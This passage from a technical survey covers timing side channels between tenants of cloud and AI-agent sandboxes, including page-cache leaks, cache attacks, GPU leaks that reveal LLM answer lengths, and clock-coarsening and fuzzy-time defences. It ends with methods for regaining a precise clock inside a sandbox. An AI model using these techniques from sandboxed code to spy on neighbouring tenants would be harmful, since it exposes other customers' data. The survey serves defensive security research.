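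Other activity on the server does not necessarily hide the signal. When up to 60 background programs read large files at once, cold reads became far slower while primed reads stayed fast, so the gap grew. But the neighbour had read the page immediately before the measurement. After a longer delay, the same activity could have pushed the page out of memory and removed the signal. As with a prompt cache, the attacker's own read also loads the page, so a second measurement is useless until the page has been removed from memory.

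### Why the storage path mattered more than the sandbox

The host's page cache holds data from files that the host can see. Suppose two microVMs start from the same image, and the host keeps both virtual disks in one large file that stores unchanged parts of the image only once. When the first microVM reads one of those parts, the host caches it, and the second microVM then reads it from memory. This happens even though each microVM has its own kernel, because both kernels send their disk requests to the same host file.

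Direct I/O removes the leak because the host no longer caches what it reads. A dedicated device also removes it, even if the two microVMs share blocks on the physical disk. Their reads don't go through a common host file, so Linux doesn't serve them from the same cached page.

A provider that moves from containers to Firecracker could therefore still have the leak, while one that already uses virtual machines could remove it by changing a disk setting. Abudraham and colleagues did not test a commercial sandbox service, and customers usually can't see the storage settings that determine whether a particular service leaks.

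### Finding a neighbour in a public cloud

An attacker who wants to spy on a particular victim first needs a sandbox on the same physical server. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) tried to get one on Azure Functions, a serverless service where customers submit short programs and Microsoft decides where to run them. They owned both the victim's and the attacker's accounts. They recognised each server by its boot time, which they calculated from the processor's cycle counter.

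Azure spread a busy function over at most four servers, but it did not try to place one customer's applications on the same servers. The attacker therefore created 64 applications and sent each a burst of requests. The applications ran on 230 servers on average, and in all five attempts at least one of those servers was also running the victim's function. The Azure experiments, including the preparatory ones, cost less than $25 in total.

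Random placement would not prevent this, because an attacker with enough programs eventually reaches most servers. Shao and colleagues propose Double-Dip, a scheduler that places a customer's new work on servers the customer already uses. If none has room, it picks the server with the fewest other customers. In a simulation with 100 servers, attackers with five accounts reached the victim's server 5.6% of the time under Double-Dip and 49.5% under a scheduler modelled on Google's. With 50 accounts, the figures were 30.6% and 100%.

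Once on the right server, an attacker can use the processor's caches to detect other programs' activity. Cloud providers generally don't let different customers share memory pages or use the same processor core at once, which rules out the simplest attacks. But all the cores on a processor usually share its largest cache, called the last-level cache. The attacker fills part of this cache with their own data, waits, and times rereading it. A slow read means another program has displaced some of the data.

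Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) carried out a cache timing attack on Google's Cloud Run service in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*. Amazon had described such attacks as impractical in its own cloud. Noise from other customers made the existing methods of preparing the attack 10 to 24 times slower than on a quiet machine, so they developed faster ones. They attacked their own container, which signed messages with a vulnerable version of ECDSA, a common signature algorithm. Each signature uses a secret random number, and learning enough bits of these numbers lets an attacker calculate the signing key. The attack recovered a median of 81% of the bits and took about 19 seconds on average once the attacker was on the same server.

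Cryptographic code is an unusually good target, because it repeats the same steps and a few leaked bits can reveal a key. The result shows that ordinary cloud noise does not stop the attack, but not that an attacker could read a document an agent was processing.

### What sandbox products reveal about the host

A sandbox can help an attacker find neighbours just by revealing details of the host. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products in their default configurations on one server, and ran 28 checks in each for host details such as processor model, total memory and disk serial numbers.

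| Product | Type of sandbox | Host details exposed |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 0 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 0 |
| arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 1 |
| gVisor | Second kernel | 2 |
| Daytona | Container | 10 |

Daytona exposed the serial numbers of the host's disks. Two sandboxes that read the same serial number are almost certainly on the same server, so an attacker could confirm that they share one without timing anything. Both Daytona and arrakis exposed the processor model, which could help an attacker adapt a cache attack to the hardware.

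These checks are part of a comparison that also covers known vulnerabilities, the speed of security updates and the number of kernel functions an attacker can reach. Andronchik and Lokhmakov excluded attacks between tenants and side channels in the processor, so E2B's score of zero doesn't mean its users are safe from timing attacks. Firecracker, which E2B relies on, leaked through the page cache in one of Abudraham and colleagues' configurations, and Shao and colleagues identified servers from a processor counter that these checks did not cover.

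### Leaks between tenants on shared GPUs

The page-cache study and the Cloud Run attack did not involve AI workloads, but three studies of graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models, did at least in part.

In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and Nazaraliyev (2025) timed traffic on NVLink, the connection between Nvidia GPUs in the same server. Within one virtual machine, they could tell apart 18 scientific and deep-learning programs. They also found a leak between virtual machines on Google's cloud, but the victim in that test was the 3D graphics program Blender.

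Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one GPU into partitions with separate processing units and memory, so that several tenants can use it. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two leaks between these partitions on the GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module. The GH200 counts how often the GPU reads each region of the processor's memory, and after 256 reads its driver software moves the data to the GPU's own, faster memory. All partitions share one pool of counters and the same driver, so an attacker's data moves later than it should if a neighbour uses up the counters or keeps the driver busy.

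Two cooperating programs could send about 8,500 bits per second through the counters, with a 1.5% error rate. By measuring delays in the driver, an attacker could also tell which of several language models a neighbour was running, with around 90% accuracy or more, and estimate how many tokens it was processing, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. Nvidia acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue, saying that the leaked information is coarse and that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection.

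Timing can leak information between tenants even when each has a whole GPU, because GPUs in one server may still share main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) had an attacker on one GPU repeatedly read a private area of main memory and time the reads. The reads slowed down when a victim on another GPU wrote to main memory.

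The slowdown depended on how widely the victim's writes were spread across memory. Before a GPU can write to a page of main memory, a hardware unit must translate the address, and if it hasn't used that page recently, it looks up the translation in main memory. These lookups compete with the attacker's reads. At 4 gigabytes per second, writes to a small area had little effect, while writes to a large one slowed each read by about 80 nanoseconds. The difference disappeared when the researchers turned the translation unit off and returned when they turned it back on.

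The researchers used this slowdown to measure the length of a language model's answers. Operators sometimes keep part of a model's data in main memory when the model is too large for the GPU. The models tested were set up this way, so they wrote to main memory throughout each answer, and a longer slowdown meant a longer answer. When the researchers fixed the answer lengths, the correlation between the attacker's ranking of answers by length and the true ranking was between 0.95 and 0.998 across five models. It fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model decided when to stop.

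Those figures come from runs in which the attacker could tell where each answer began and ended. In tests on three of the larger models, the attacker could do this in only six of nine runs. Detection failed when requests came a second or less apart, and the researchers did not solve the problem of overlapping requests.

The attacker could also sometimes tell whether the model had refused a request, since refusals are often short. On one small model, this worked 95.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It failed on Mistral 7B, which answered nearly all the forbidden questions at full length.

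The attacker did no better than chance in a more realistic set-up, in which Song, Cao and colleagues ran vLLM with LMCache, a program that can keep the KV cache in main memory. The system's writes came in short bursts, even when it handled 48 requests together. The attack is therefore more relevant to a large model on a lightly used server than to a busy commercial service.

Most of these attacks ran on a GPU, which a code interpreter often doesn't have. But in one test by Song, Cao and colleagues, a program on the CPU detected a GPU's memory writes with an AUC of 0.93. The GPU was running an artificial, write-heavy program, so the test shows that a CPU program can detect the signal, but not that tool code could measure a real model's answers.

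### Removing the shared resource

A provider that does not want to rely on a less precise clock can remove the shared resource behind each leak.

Sandboxes can avoid sharing a page cache by using direct I/O or a dedicated storage device. Each sandbox must then read common files for itself and keep its own copy in memory. Abudraham and colleagues did not measure this overhead, but the tradeoff is the same as with separate prompt caches.

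A dedicated host is not shared with other customers. For a workload of 30 million short requests a year, Shao and colleagues estimated that the cheapest dedicated server would cost $323 a month from Amazon and $444 from Microsoft, compared with $17 and $33 for the serverless versions. One dedicated server may also be too small for sudden bursts of requests, and it does not protect a customer's agents from each other if an outsider takes control of one.

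Partitioning the processor's caches is cheaper. The operating system can do it without special hardware, because a page's address in memory determines which part of a large cache it can occupy. Pages that compete for the same part have the same "colour". For a cache of size S with w slots at each position, and pages of size P,

number of colours = S / (w × P)

A 256-kilobyte cache with eight slots per position and 4-kilobyte pages has 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours. If one tenant gets only pages of the first four colours and another gets the rest, neither can displace the other's data. A 32-kilobyte cache of the same design, a typical size for the innermost cache of a processor core, has only one colour, so the system can't divide it this way.

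Some processors can also divide a cache in hardware. *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data* (2026) calls partitioning the strongest defence against attacks that displace data, but notes that it conflicts with letting several tenants write to the same data. The paper proposes dividing only the labels that record what is in the cache and keeping the data in a common pool. So far this design exists only in simulation.

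Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) combined colouring with other measures in *Time Protection*. They argue that an operating system should isolate programs in time as it already isolates them in memory, and they built such a system from seL4, a small kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness.

- Each tenant gets memory of different colours and a separate copy of the kernel, because even shared kernel code leaves traces in the cache.
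- When a core switches between tenants, the kernel clears the small caches and other records that it cannot divide.
- Clearing takes longer if the previous tenant has changed a lot of data, which would itself leak information, so the kernel always waits for a fixed worst-case time before the next tenant starts.
- The kernel touches the little data that its copies still share in a fixed order, and it blocks interrupts that belong to other tenants.

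Ge and colleagues measured each leak as the average number of bits that a receiver could learn from one signal. On an Intel processor, the innermost data cache leaked 4 bits before protection and 0.0006 afterwards, which is indistinguishable from zero. The next cache leaked 2.7 bits before protection and still leaked 0.05 afterwards. They attribute this remaining leak to the processor loading data in advance, since turning that feature off reduced it to 0.006 bits. The protection also stopped an attack that had read a decryption key from another core.

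With half of the cache, most test programs on the Intel processor ran less than 2% slower, and the fixed waiting time added about 0.7%. These figures come from a research kernel on hardware that was already several years old. Ge and colleagues expect the same division to take much more work in other systems. Tenants also cannot share any page of memory under colouring, so it would end the sharing behind the page-cache leak but require duplicate copies.

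Time protection is weaker against two programs that cooperate. One could signal to the other by using a lot of memory bandwidth or none, and Ge and colleagues knew of no adequate way to divide that bandwidth. To confine code that must not leak data, their design runs only one tenant at a time across all the cores, which would hardly be practical for a provider with thousands of agents. Ge and colleagues considered it impossible to prevent covert channels in a public cloud, where tenants can communicate with the outside world anyway, and aimed only to stop side channels there.

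They also thought that side-channel attacks through the memory bus were probably infeasible. Song, Cao and colleagues have since measured answer lengths from competition for the memory controller, which dividing the processor's caches would not prevent. Their remedy is to place tenants on different controllers. On a server with two processors, each with its own memory, a victim on the same controller slowed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds, while a victim on the other controller slowed them by only 0.3 nanoseconds. But that server has room for only two tenants who do not trust each other.

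## Coarsening, freezing and jittering the sandbox clock

Giving every tenant a separate disk, cache or memory controller stops a leak at its source, but few providers can afford that for thousands of short-lived sandboxes. Instead, they can keep the hardware shared and make the time differences harder to measure. A provider can coarsen the clock that sandboxed code reads by enlarging its grain, the smallest step by which it advances. It can also freeze the clock while the code computes, or add jitter, which is random variation in the readings.

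### The clocks inside a sandbox

Code can read the time in several ways, and a provider has to deal with each of them.

| Clock | How code reads it | Where the provider can change it |
|---|---|---|
| System call | Asks the operating system for the time | The kernel |
| Processor counter | Runs a single instruction | The hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), which can intercept the instruction |
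| Language function | Calls, for example, `Date.now()` in JavaScript | The language runtime |
| File time | Writes to a file and reads the time of the last change | The file system |
| Timer | Asks to be woken after a set delay and counts the wake-ups | The kernel or the language runtime |

An attacker will use the finest clock available. If a provider rounds a language's time function to 1 millisecond but leaves the processor counter readable, native code still has a clock that advances billions of times per second. Filtering system calls doesn't block all access to the time either, because Linux programs can read it through code in their own memory, usually without calling the kernel.

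A language runtime is easier to control because its programs can do only what the language offers. For virtual machines, *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) showed that the Xen hypervisor can reduce the precision of the processor counter.

W3C's *High Resolution Time* (2026), a draft web standard, distinguishes two clocks available to JavaScript in a browser. The wall clock follows the date and can jump backwards when the computer corrects it. The monotonic clock never goes back and is better for measuring durations. The draft applies the same coarsening step to readings from both, since code could otherwise use whichever clock was not coarsened.

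Anything else that happens at a regular rate can serve as a clock. *System and method for reducing timing channels in digital data processing systems*, a Digital Equipment Corporation patent by Hu, Kahn and colleagues, lists several examples. A program can use the time slots in which the system lets it run, or send a series of disk requests and wait for each to finish. It can also start printing text to a terminal, cancel the job, and count the characters that appeared.

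Browsers have many more of these implicit clocks. Kohlbrenner and Shacham (2016), in *Trusted Browsers for Uncertain Times*, played a hidden video that changed colour with every frame to get a clock that ticked 60 times per second. Subtitles that changed every millisecond gave them a finer one. They didn't claim to have found every implicit clock, and they doubted that anyone could find and fix them all one at a time.

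### When a coarser clock leaks more

A coarse clock with grain g shows, at true time t,

c(t) = ⌊t/g⌋ · g

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With a grain of 2, the clock shows 0 until time 2, then 2 until time 4, and so on. Two events look simultaneous if no tick falls between them.

A clock with a larger grain usually hides more, but it can sometimes leak more. Suppose an operation starts at time 0 and takes 2 units for one secret and 3 units for another. A clock with grain 2 reads 2 when the operation finishes in either case, so the attacker learns nothing. A clock with grain 3 reads 0 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the attacker learns the secret from a single reading. The coarser clock leaks more here because one of its ticks separates the two finishing times.

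Vasilikos and colleagues, who gave this example, also proved that multiplying the grain by a whole number never increases the leak if the system is deterministic, meaning that each secret always produces the same timings. Every tick of the new clock is also a tick of the old one, so someone with the old clock could calculate every reading of the new one by rounding down further. In the example, a grain of 4 or 6 would hide the difference just as a grain of 2 does. A provider with a 100-microsecond clock should therefore move to 200 microseconds or 1 millisecond, not 150 microseconds.

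The proof doesn't cover systems whose timings vary at random. Vasilikos and colleagues studied one such system, a sensor that signs its data with a 1,024-bit RSA key. Signing takes 1,025 units of time, plus one more for each key bit that is 1. The sensor then waits a random 1 to 10 units and sends the result after a further random delay. The attacker reads the clock once, when the message goes out.

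They measured the leak in bits, where each bit doubles the attacker's best chance of guessing the key on the first try. With a grain of 1, the leak was about 6.7 bits, which multiplies that chance by about 100. It fell to 1 bit for grains above 678. The decline was uneven, though, since a grain of 520 leaked about 1.58 bits, more than the roughly 1.43 bits leaked by a grain of 514. Replacing a grain with a whole multiple of itself never increased the leak in their calculations, although they could not prove this for random systems in general. None of these leaks would endanger the key, because even perfect timing would reveal only how many 1s it contains.

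Even so, the increase from 514 to 520 is small compared with the overall fall. According to Vasilikos and colleagues, Mantel and Sudbrock (2007) also found that a larger grain reduced the capacity of a covert channel based on interrupts, the signals devices send to make the processor handle an event. The exceptions matter most when an attacker is trying to distinguish a few fixed durations and a tick may fall between them.

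### Averaging many coarse readings

Code rarely starts an operation exactly on a tick. If it starts at a random point between ticks, a coarse clock sometimes shows that time has passed and sometimes doesn't, and the average of many readings reveals the true duration.

If a clock ticks once per millisecond and an operation lasts 0.10 milliseconds, a tick falls within the operation 10% of the time. The attacker then reads a duration of 1 millisecond, and otherwise reads 0. The readings average 0.10 milliseconds, which is the true duration. An operation that lasts 0.15 milliseconds gives a reading of 1 millisecond in 15% of cases, so its readings average 0.15 milliseconds.

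For a duration d shorter than the grain g, a reading has a variance of d(g − d). To separate two durations by z standard errors, the attacker needs the following number of readings of each:

n = z² [d₁(g − d₁) + d₂(g − d₂)] / (d₂ − d₁)²

With z = 3 and the figures above, this is 9 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 780. The two sets of operations take only 0.2 seconds in total. W3C likewise warns that repetition and statistics can still yield precise estimates from its own clock.

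When both durations are much shorter than the grain, n grows roughly in proportion to the grain. Enlarging the grain from 1 to 100 milliseconds raises n from 780 to about 90,000 readings of each duration, which still take only 22 seconds to collect. Coarsening therefore slows this kind of attack but doesn't stop it if the attacker can repeat the operation and nothing else disturbs the timings.

Coarsening the clock works much better against leaks that an attacker can test only once. In the page-cache experiment with Firecracker, an average read took about 240 microseconds from disk and 134 microseconds if another sandbox had already read the page. If the clock ticked once per millisecond and reads started at random moments, a tick would fall within about 24% of the slow reads and 13% of the fast ones. The attacker would learn little from a single measurement and couldn't repeat it, because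 the first read loads the page into memory.

These calculations assume that the attacker uses only the clock's readings. If the ticks are regular, sandboxed code can also count its own steps between them to estimate how long remains until the next tick. This is one way to regain a precise clock, and the main reason to make the ticks irregular.

### Fuzzy time

Digital Equipment Corporation introduced irregular ticks in its VAX security kernel, which ran virtual machines holding data of different secrecy levels on one computer. Wei-Ming Hu described the method in 1991 under the name fuzzy time. In a later paper, Hu defined it as a collection of techniques that make all the clocks available to a program noisy.

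The most serious threat was a covert channel between two processors that shared a bus, the connection to memory. Each millisecond, a program with secret data either flooded the bus with requests or left it idle, while a program on the other processor measured how quickly its own requests went through. Gray explained in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* (1993) that this channel could carry more than 1,000 bits per second.

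Fuzzy time left the bus alone and attacked the receiver's clock. The kernel kept accurate time for itself but updated the time that programs could see only at random moments, and showed it only to a tenth of a second. It also controlled the implicit clocks by holding back events until a random tick:

- On a "down tick", the kernel started the disk, terminal and network operations that programs had requested.
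- On an "up tick", it delivered the results and told programs which operations had finished.

On a single-processor computer, the two kinds of tick alternated, and up ticks came 20 milliseconds apart on average. On a multiprocessor computer, each processor had its own random up ticks. The receiver in the bus attack could take about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000, and the sender couldn't tell when each reading began or ended.

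Hu reported that the channel fell below 10 bits per second. Hu's team told Gray that they had got this figure by writing an attack and measuring its speed. An attacker can therefore send at least that much, but a better attack might send more. Gray tried to calculate the true limit and failed, as Hu's team had. Even a tenth of a second of signalling allows 2¹⁰⁰ different sequences, far too many to search for the best.

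Trostle (1993) found a faster channel in a model of the same system, with a predicted rate of about 50 bits per second, or one bit per up tick. As Kohlbrenner and Shacham describe it, the sender either used its whole time slot or gave it up early, which changed how many messages other programs could exchange before the next tick. Trostle proposed changes to the scheduler, which decides what runs next, to close or narrow this channel.

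Fuzzy time used 5% to 6% of the processor's time in tests with several programs running at once. Gray objected that this figure ignored delays. An operation requested at a random moment waits at least 10 milliseconds on average for the next down tick, and its result waits about as long for an up tick. Programs that need accurate time to control equipment might not work at all. The kernel also needed so many random numbers that its designers accepted a weaker generator. Anyone who could predict the ticks could undo much of the protection.

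### Which kinds of noise average out

The simplest form of jitter adds a new random error to every clock reading. It is also the weakest form, because independent errors average out, as random delays do.

Suppose each clock reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond. A duration is the difference between two readings, so its variance is 2 square milliseconds. To tell a duration of 0.10 milliseconds from one of 0.15 milliseconds at three standard errors, the attacker needs 9 × (2 + 2) / 0.0025 = 14,400 measurements of each, compared with 780 for a clock with a 1-millisecond grain.

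If each clock reading has an independent random error, the attacker can read the clock a hundred times just before the operation and a hundred times just after it, then average each group. This cuts the error to a tenth, even for an operation that can happen only once. Independent errors would also sometimes make the clock run backwards. W3C's draft forbids this for the monotonic clock, so a browser that follows the draft can't add errors in this way.

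A better design makes the noise consistent, so that the same moment always gives the same reading. The defender shifts each tick once by a random amount, and the reading changes only when the shifted tick arrives. Reading the clock again between ticks then reveals nothing new. Fuzzy time has this property, since the visible time changes only at ticks. The attacker must instead repeat the whole operation across different ticks, which can still reveal its average duration if the operation is repeatable.

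One hardware design applied the same idea to the processor counter. According to Kohlbrenner and Shacham, Martin and colleagues divided the processor's work into periods of random length. An instruction that reads the counter waits until the current period ends, then returns a random value from that period.

Most systems also need to keep the clock's error bounded, which helps the attacker. If the visible clock is never more than L behind the real time, it measures any duration, however long, to within L. An attacker who times 10,000 repetitions as one block therefore learns their average length to within L/10,000. This is a simple case of amplification, which enlarges a small difference until an imprecise clock can measure it. An error that kept growing would prevent this, but the clock would then drift too far from the real time to be useful for ordinary work.

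### Fuzzy time in the browser

Browsers first responded to timing attacks by rounding their clocks. In 2015, the privacy-focused Tor Browser rounded its precise JavaScript clock to 100 milliseconds, and Chrome and Firefox later rounded theirs to 5 microseconds. Kohlbrenner and Shacham showed that attackers could still count between the regular ticks and use all the implicit clocks. They proposed bringing fuzzy time to browsers instead.

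Kohlbrenner and Shacham's ideal design, Fermata, would put every exchange between a web page and the rest of the browser into a queue and release it at random ticks. The visible time would change only at those ticks, which come every g/2 on average for a clock with grain g. If an attacker can send at most one bit per tick, the channel carries at most 2/g bits per second, or 20 for a grain of 100 milliseconds. Based on the earlier analysis of fuzzy time, they argue that more sophisticated signals would add little to this rate.

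They expected to allow leaks of about 50 bits per second in normal use and 10 for sensitive tasks. Whether that is low enough depends on the secret. One earlier attack tested whether a user had visited particular websites, checking 60 or more addresses per second. Identifying a user this way might take 10,000 addresses, which would need less than three minutes at that speed but about 17 minutes at 10 bits per second. A 128-bit encryption key would leak in less than three seconds at 50 bits per second and in about 13 seconds at 10. The protection is stronger against attacks on the processor's caches, which rely on timing differences of about 100 nanoseconds that may be impossible to detect with such a clock.

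Building Fermata would have required redesigning the browser, so Kohlbrenner and Shacham modified Firefox instead and called the result Fuzzyfox. It paused the browser's main queue of tasks at random intervals, updated the clock only during those pauses, and delayed outgoing web requests. With a grain of 100 milliseconds, counting steps between ticks no longer improved the attacker's measurements, and the video and subtitle clocks became much coarser. But Fuzzyfox did not delay incoming network traffic, and the speech function might still have provided a better clock.

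The table shows the average time that each browser took to reload a page of Google search results, over ten attempts.

| Browser | Reload time |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.82 seconds |
| Fuzzyfox, grain of 5 milliseconds | 0.94 seconds |
| Fuzzyfox, grain of 10 milliseconds | 1.03 seconds |
| Fuzzyfox, grain of 100 milliseconds | 2.86 seconds |
| Tor Browser | 3.78 seconds |

The delay depended on how many requests had to follow one another. Requests sent together could leave at the same tick, but when each script loaded the next, every step had to wait for a new tick. An AI agent that makes a long series of short tool calls would be delayed in the same way. Kohlbrenner and Shacham considered a grain of up to 5 milliseconds acceptable for ordinary users, and 100 milliseconds for people who already put up with Tor Browser's delays.

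Firefox later included Fuzzyfox as an optional setting, but the browser's developers decided to remove it. *Intent to Remove*, a message signed "tom", warned that users who enabled it would probably notice stuttering and slowness, and nobody had time to find out why. The message suggested that a clock grain of 250 microseconds, and ideally 1 millisecond, should be usable. Both are far below the 40 milliseconds that Fermata's formula requires for 50 bits per second.

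### What browsers use now

The current W3C draft, from March 2026, sets a minimum grain of 100 microseconds for ordinary pages and 5 microseconds for "cross-origin isolated" pages. Isolated pages opt in to restrictions that keep other websites' data out of their process unless those sites agree, so they could steal less with a precise clock. Browsers may use a larger grain and may choose whether and how to add jitter.

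Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, adopted the two limits after the standard introduced them. Until then, the resolution of its clock had depended on whether the browser ran different sites in separate processes. In *Request for position*, a 2021 message asking the makers of Safari's engine for their view, Chromium's developers explained that the change would make the clock coarser for ordinary pages and finer for isolated ones, even on Android phones.

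Other browsers were stricter with ordinary pages. In October 2020, Firefox used a grain of 1 millisecond with jitter for ordinary pages and 20 microseconds without jitter for isolated pages. Firefox's stronger setting, meant to stop websites from recognising a user's computer, raised the grain to 100 milliseconds with jitter for both kinds of page. Safari also used a grain of 1 millisecond.

By the formula for averaging, an attacker trying to detect a very short event needs about 20 times as many readings on a 100-microsecond clock as on a 5-microsecond one. The 5-microsecond limit relies on keeping secrets out of the attacker's process, which would not be enough for a tool sandbox that shares the processor's caches or the disk with its neighbours. A provider that runs agents' JavaScript in a browser engine should therefore not assume that the isolated setting is safe.

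W3C's draft calls complete protection against timing attacks "practically impossible", even with these limits. Either every operation would have to take the same time regardless of the secret, or the page would have to lose access to all timers and counters. The draft also notes that the industry has not agreed on how coarse a clock should be.

### Stopping the clock during computation

The language runtime Cloudflare Workers freezes its clock rather than rounding it. According to Cloudflare's *Performance and timers*, the time that code can read advances only after input or output, such as a network request or a read from storage. The company introduced this to defend against Spectre, a group of attacks in which a processor works ahead on data it should not use and leaves traces that an attacker can find by timing memory accesses.

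If a program on Cloudflare Workers reads the clock before and after running a loop a million times, the two readings are the same. They differ only if the program does something like fetch a web page in between, and then the difference is the real duration of the fetch. The browser-style precise clock returns the same value as the ordinary one. If a program sets a timer to run a function after 10 milliseconds, Cloudflare runs it once other waiting events have finished, without the full delay. Workers also can't start a second thread, which could otherwise count steps and act as a clock.

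A frozen clock is in effect a coarse clock that ticks only when the program performs input or output. On a rounded clock, an attacker can estimate the length of a short computation by repeating it, because the fraction of runs that span a tick reveals its length. No run spans a tick on a frozen clock, so every measurement is zero and averaging doesn't help.

To get a useful reading, the program has to perform input or output after the computation, and the clock then jumps forward by their combined time. Suppose a computation takes either 0.10 or 0.15 milliseconds, and the attacker follows it with a network request whose duration has a standard deviation of 1 millisecond. By the formula for simple averaging, the attacker needs 2 × (3 × 1/0.05)² = 7,200 readings of each case to tell the two apart. Freezing therefore replaces a precise local measurement with a noisy one, much like a measurement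 from a remote timer (a clock outside the sandbox that the code consults over the network). It protects well against timing differences of 100 nanoseconds but much less well against differences of a millisecond.

Freezing the clock doesn't hide timing leaks from input and output operations. If a tool sandbox updated its clock after every file read, code inside could still measure how long the read took, and so tell whether a neighbour had already loaded the page. Calls to a hosted model with a shared prompt cache could leak in the same way. To address these leaks, the provider would have to round the clock updates as well, delay the results or stop sharing the cache.

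The clock runs normally when developers test a Worker on their own computers, so they can still find slow code there. They lose this timing information for real traffic on the live service.

### Coarsening only on request

A permanently coarse clock affects every program on a machine, even when none is handling a secret. *On-Demand Time Blurring to Support Side-Channel Defense* (Liu, Gao and Reiter, 2017) proposes letting the potential victim decide when the clock is coarsened. Before a virtual machine starts a sensitive operation, it requests that the hypervisor make the processor counter less precise for everyone on the server, and it cancels the request afterwards.

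The request specifies how many of the counter's last binary digits the hypervisor should replace with zeros. Zeroing n digits gives a grain of 2ⁿ processor cycles. Liu and colleagues suggest, for example, 8 digits for AES encryption and 12 for the slower RSA. On their 3.6 GHz processor, these give grains of about 71 nanoseconds and 1.1 microseconds. If several virtual machines make requests at once, the hypervisor applies the largest. Each additional digit doubles the grain, so by the result of Vasilikos and colleagues, requesting more protection can't increase the leak in a deterministic system.

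They tested the idea on two covert channels between virtual machines. One carried 7,400 to 27,100 bits per second by displacing the receiver's data from the processor's largest cache. The other carried 246 to 8,400 bits per second by slowing the memory bus. As they removed more digits, the share of bits that arrived correctly fell slowly at first, then dropped steeply towards the 50% expected from guessing. The cache channel failed after fewer digits were removed than the bus channel did, because it relies on smaller time differences.

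The receiver in these tests could choose the best threshold for each setting but did not use error correction or other known improvements. Liu and colleagues argue that any defence that defeats covert channels should also defeat similar side channels, which is reasonable for the attacks they ran. But their grains are much smaller than the 5 microseconds that browsers allow isolated pages, so an attacker who can average many readings, or count steps between the regular ticks, would probably recover much of the signal.

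The delay depends on how often a program changes the setting. Liu and colleagues changed it with a processor feature called VMFUNC, which took 160 cycles, instead of a normal hypervisor call, which took 1,622. Their most finely adjusted web server made 65,596 requests to change the setting while sending a 1-megabyte file. These requests take about 3 milliseconds in total with VMFUNC, compared with about 30 for normal calls.

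In the encryption tests, running times stayed within about 6% of those on an unmodified system. On-demand coarsening was sometimes faster than permanent coarsening, especially for RSA, where the sensitive steps took up 30% to 40% of the running time. More precise control did not always improve performance on the web server. The version that made 65,596 requests handled the least traffic, while one that protected slightly longer stretches of code, and so made only 1,402 requests, did consistently better than permanent coarsening. Programs on neighbouring virtual machines slowed down very little, except for one that used a lot of memory.

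The scheme isn't ready for use on ordinary servers. Processors support only one VMFUNC operation, which switches between memory maps, and the prototype uses it to carry requests instead. This interferes with the operation's normal use and works for only one virtual machine at a time. Developers must also find every sensitive piece of code themselves. A hostile tenant could disrupt others by requesting a very coarse clock, which Liu and colleagues propose to prevent with limits or charges.

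Any tenant can tell from the change in the counter's grain that somebody on the server has started a sensitive operation. Liu and colleagues consider this a minor risk because attackers can often find that out anyway, or trigger the operation themselves. It would matter more on a lightly used model server, where the changes could reveal when each private request arrives and how long it takes. A busy server would be handling private text almost all the time, so its clock would in effect always be coarse.

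## How sandboxed code regains a precise clock

Coarsening or freezing the sandbox clock does not remove the time differences themselves. Sandboxed code can still exploit them if it gets finer readings from the clock, builds a new one, enlarges the differences or gets the time from outside the sandbox. Each method relies on something that ordinary programs also use, so blocking it restricts those programs too.

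| Method | What blocks it | What legitimate code loses |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the clock's ticks | Irregular ticks, or a clock frozen during computation | Accurate timing of short operations |
| Counting in a parallel thread | No threads, or no memory shared between them | The ability to work on the same data with several processor cores |
| Amplification | Nothing completely, but short limits on running time weaken it | Long computations |
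| Remote timer | No network access, including name lookups | Downloads, package installation and calls to other services |

### Finding the ticks

A program can turn a coarse clock with regular ticks into a finer one. It first counts how many times it can repeat a simple step between two ticks. It then starts the operation right after a tick and, when the operation ends, counts steps until the next tick. Suppose the clock ticks every 100 milliseconds and 5,000 steps fit between ticks, so each step takes 20 microseconds. If the program counts 1,500 steps after the operation, 30 milliseconds remained before the next tick, so the operation took 70 milliseconds. Schwarz, Maurice and colleagues used this method in *Fantastic Timers and Where to Find Them* (2017) to recover a resolution of 15 microseconds from a 100-millisecond clock.

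An attacker often only needs to tell a slow operation from a fast one. The attacker's code can add a fixed amount of work after the operation, chosen so that only the slow case runs past the next clock tick. On a 10-microsecond clock, Schwarz and colleagues correctly classified more than 80% of operations whose lengths differed by 0.9 microseconds, and misclassified none.

Irregular ticks and frozen clocks disrupt both methods, but some attacks need only a coarse clock. In *Prime+Probe 1, JavaScript 0*, Shusterman, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) counted how many times a web page could read through a large block of memory in each 100-millisecond interval. The count fell when other pages were using the processor's cache. From 30 seconds of counts, they correctly identified which of 100 websites the user was loading in 45.8% to 90.5% of cases, depending on the processor, compared with 1% for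 guessing.

### Counting in a second thread

A program can build its own clock from two threads, parts of the program that run at the same time. One thread keeps adding 1 to a number in shared memory, and the other reads the number before and after an operation. *Hacky Racers* (Xiao and Ainsworth, 2022) reports that such a counter reached a precision of 2 to 15 nanoseconds in a browser. That is fine enough to tell whether data came from the processor's cache or from main memory.

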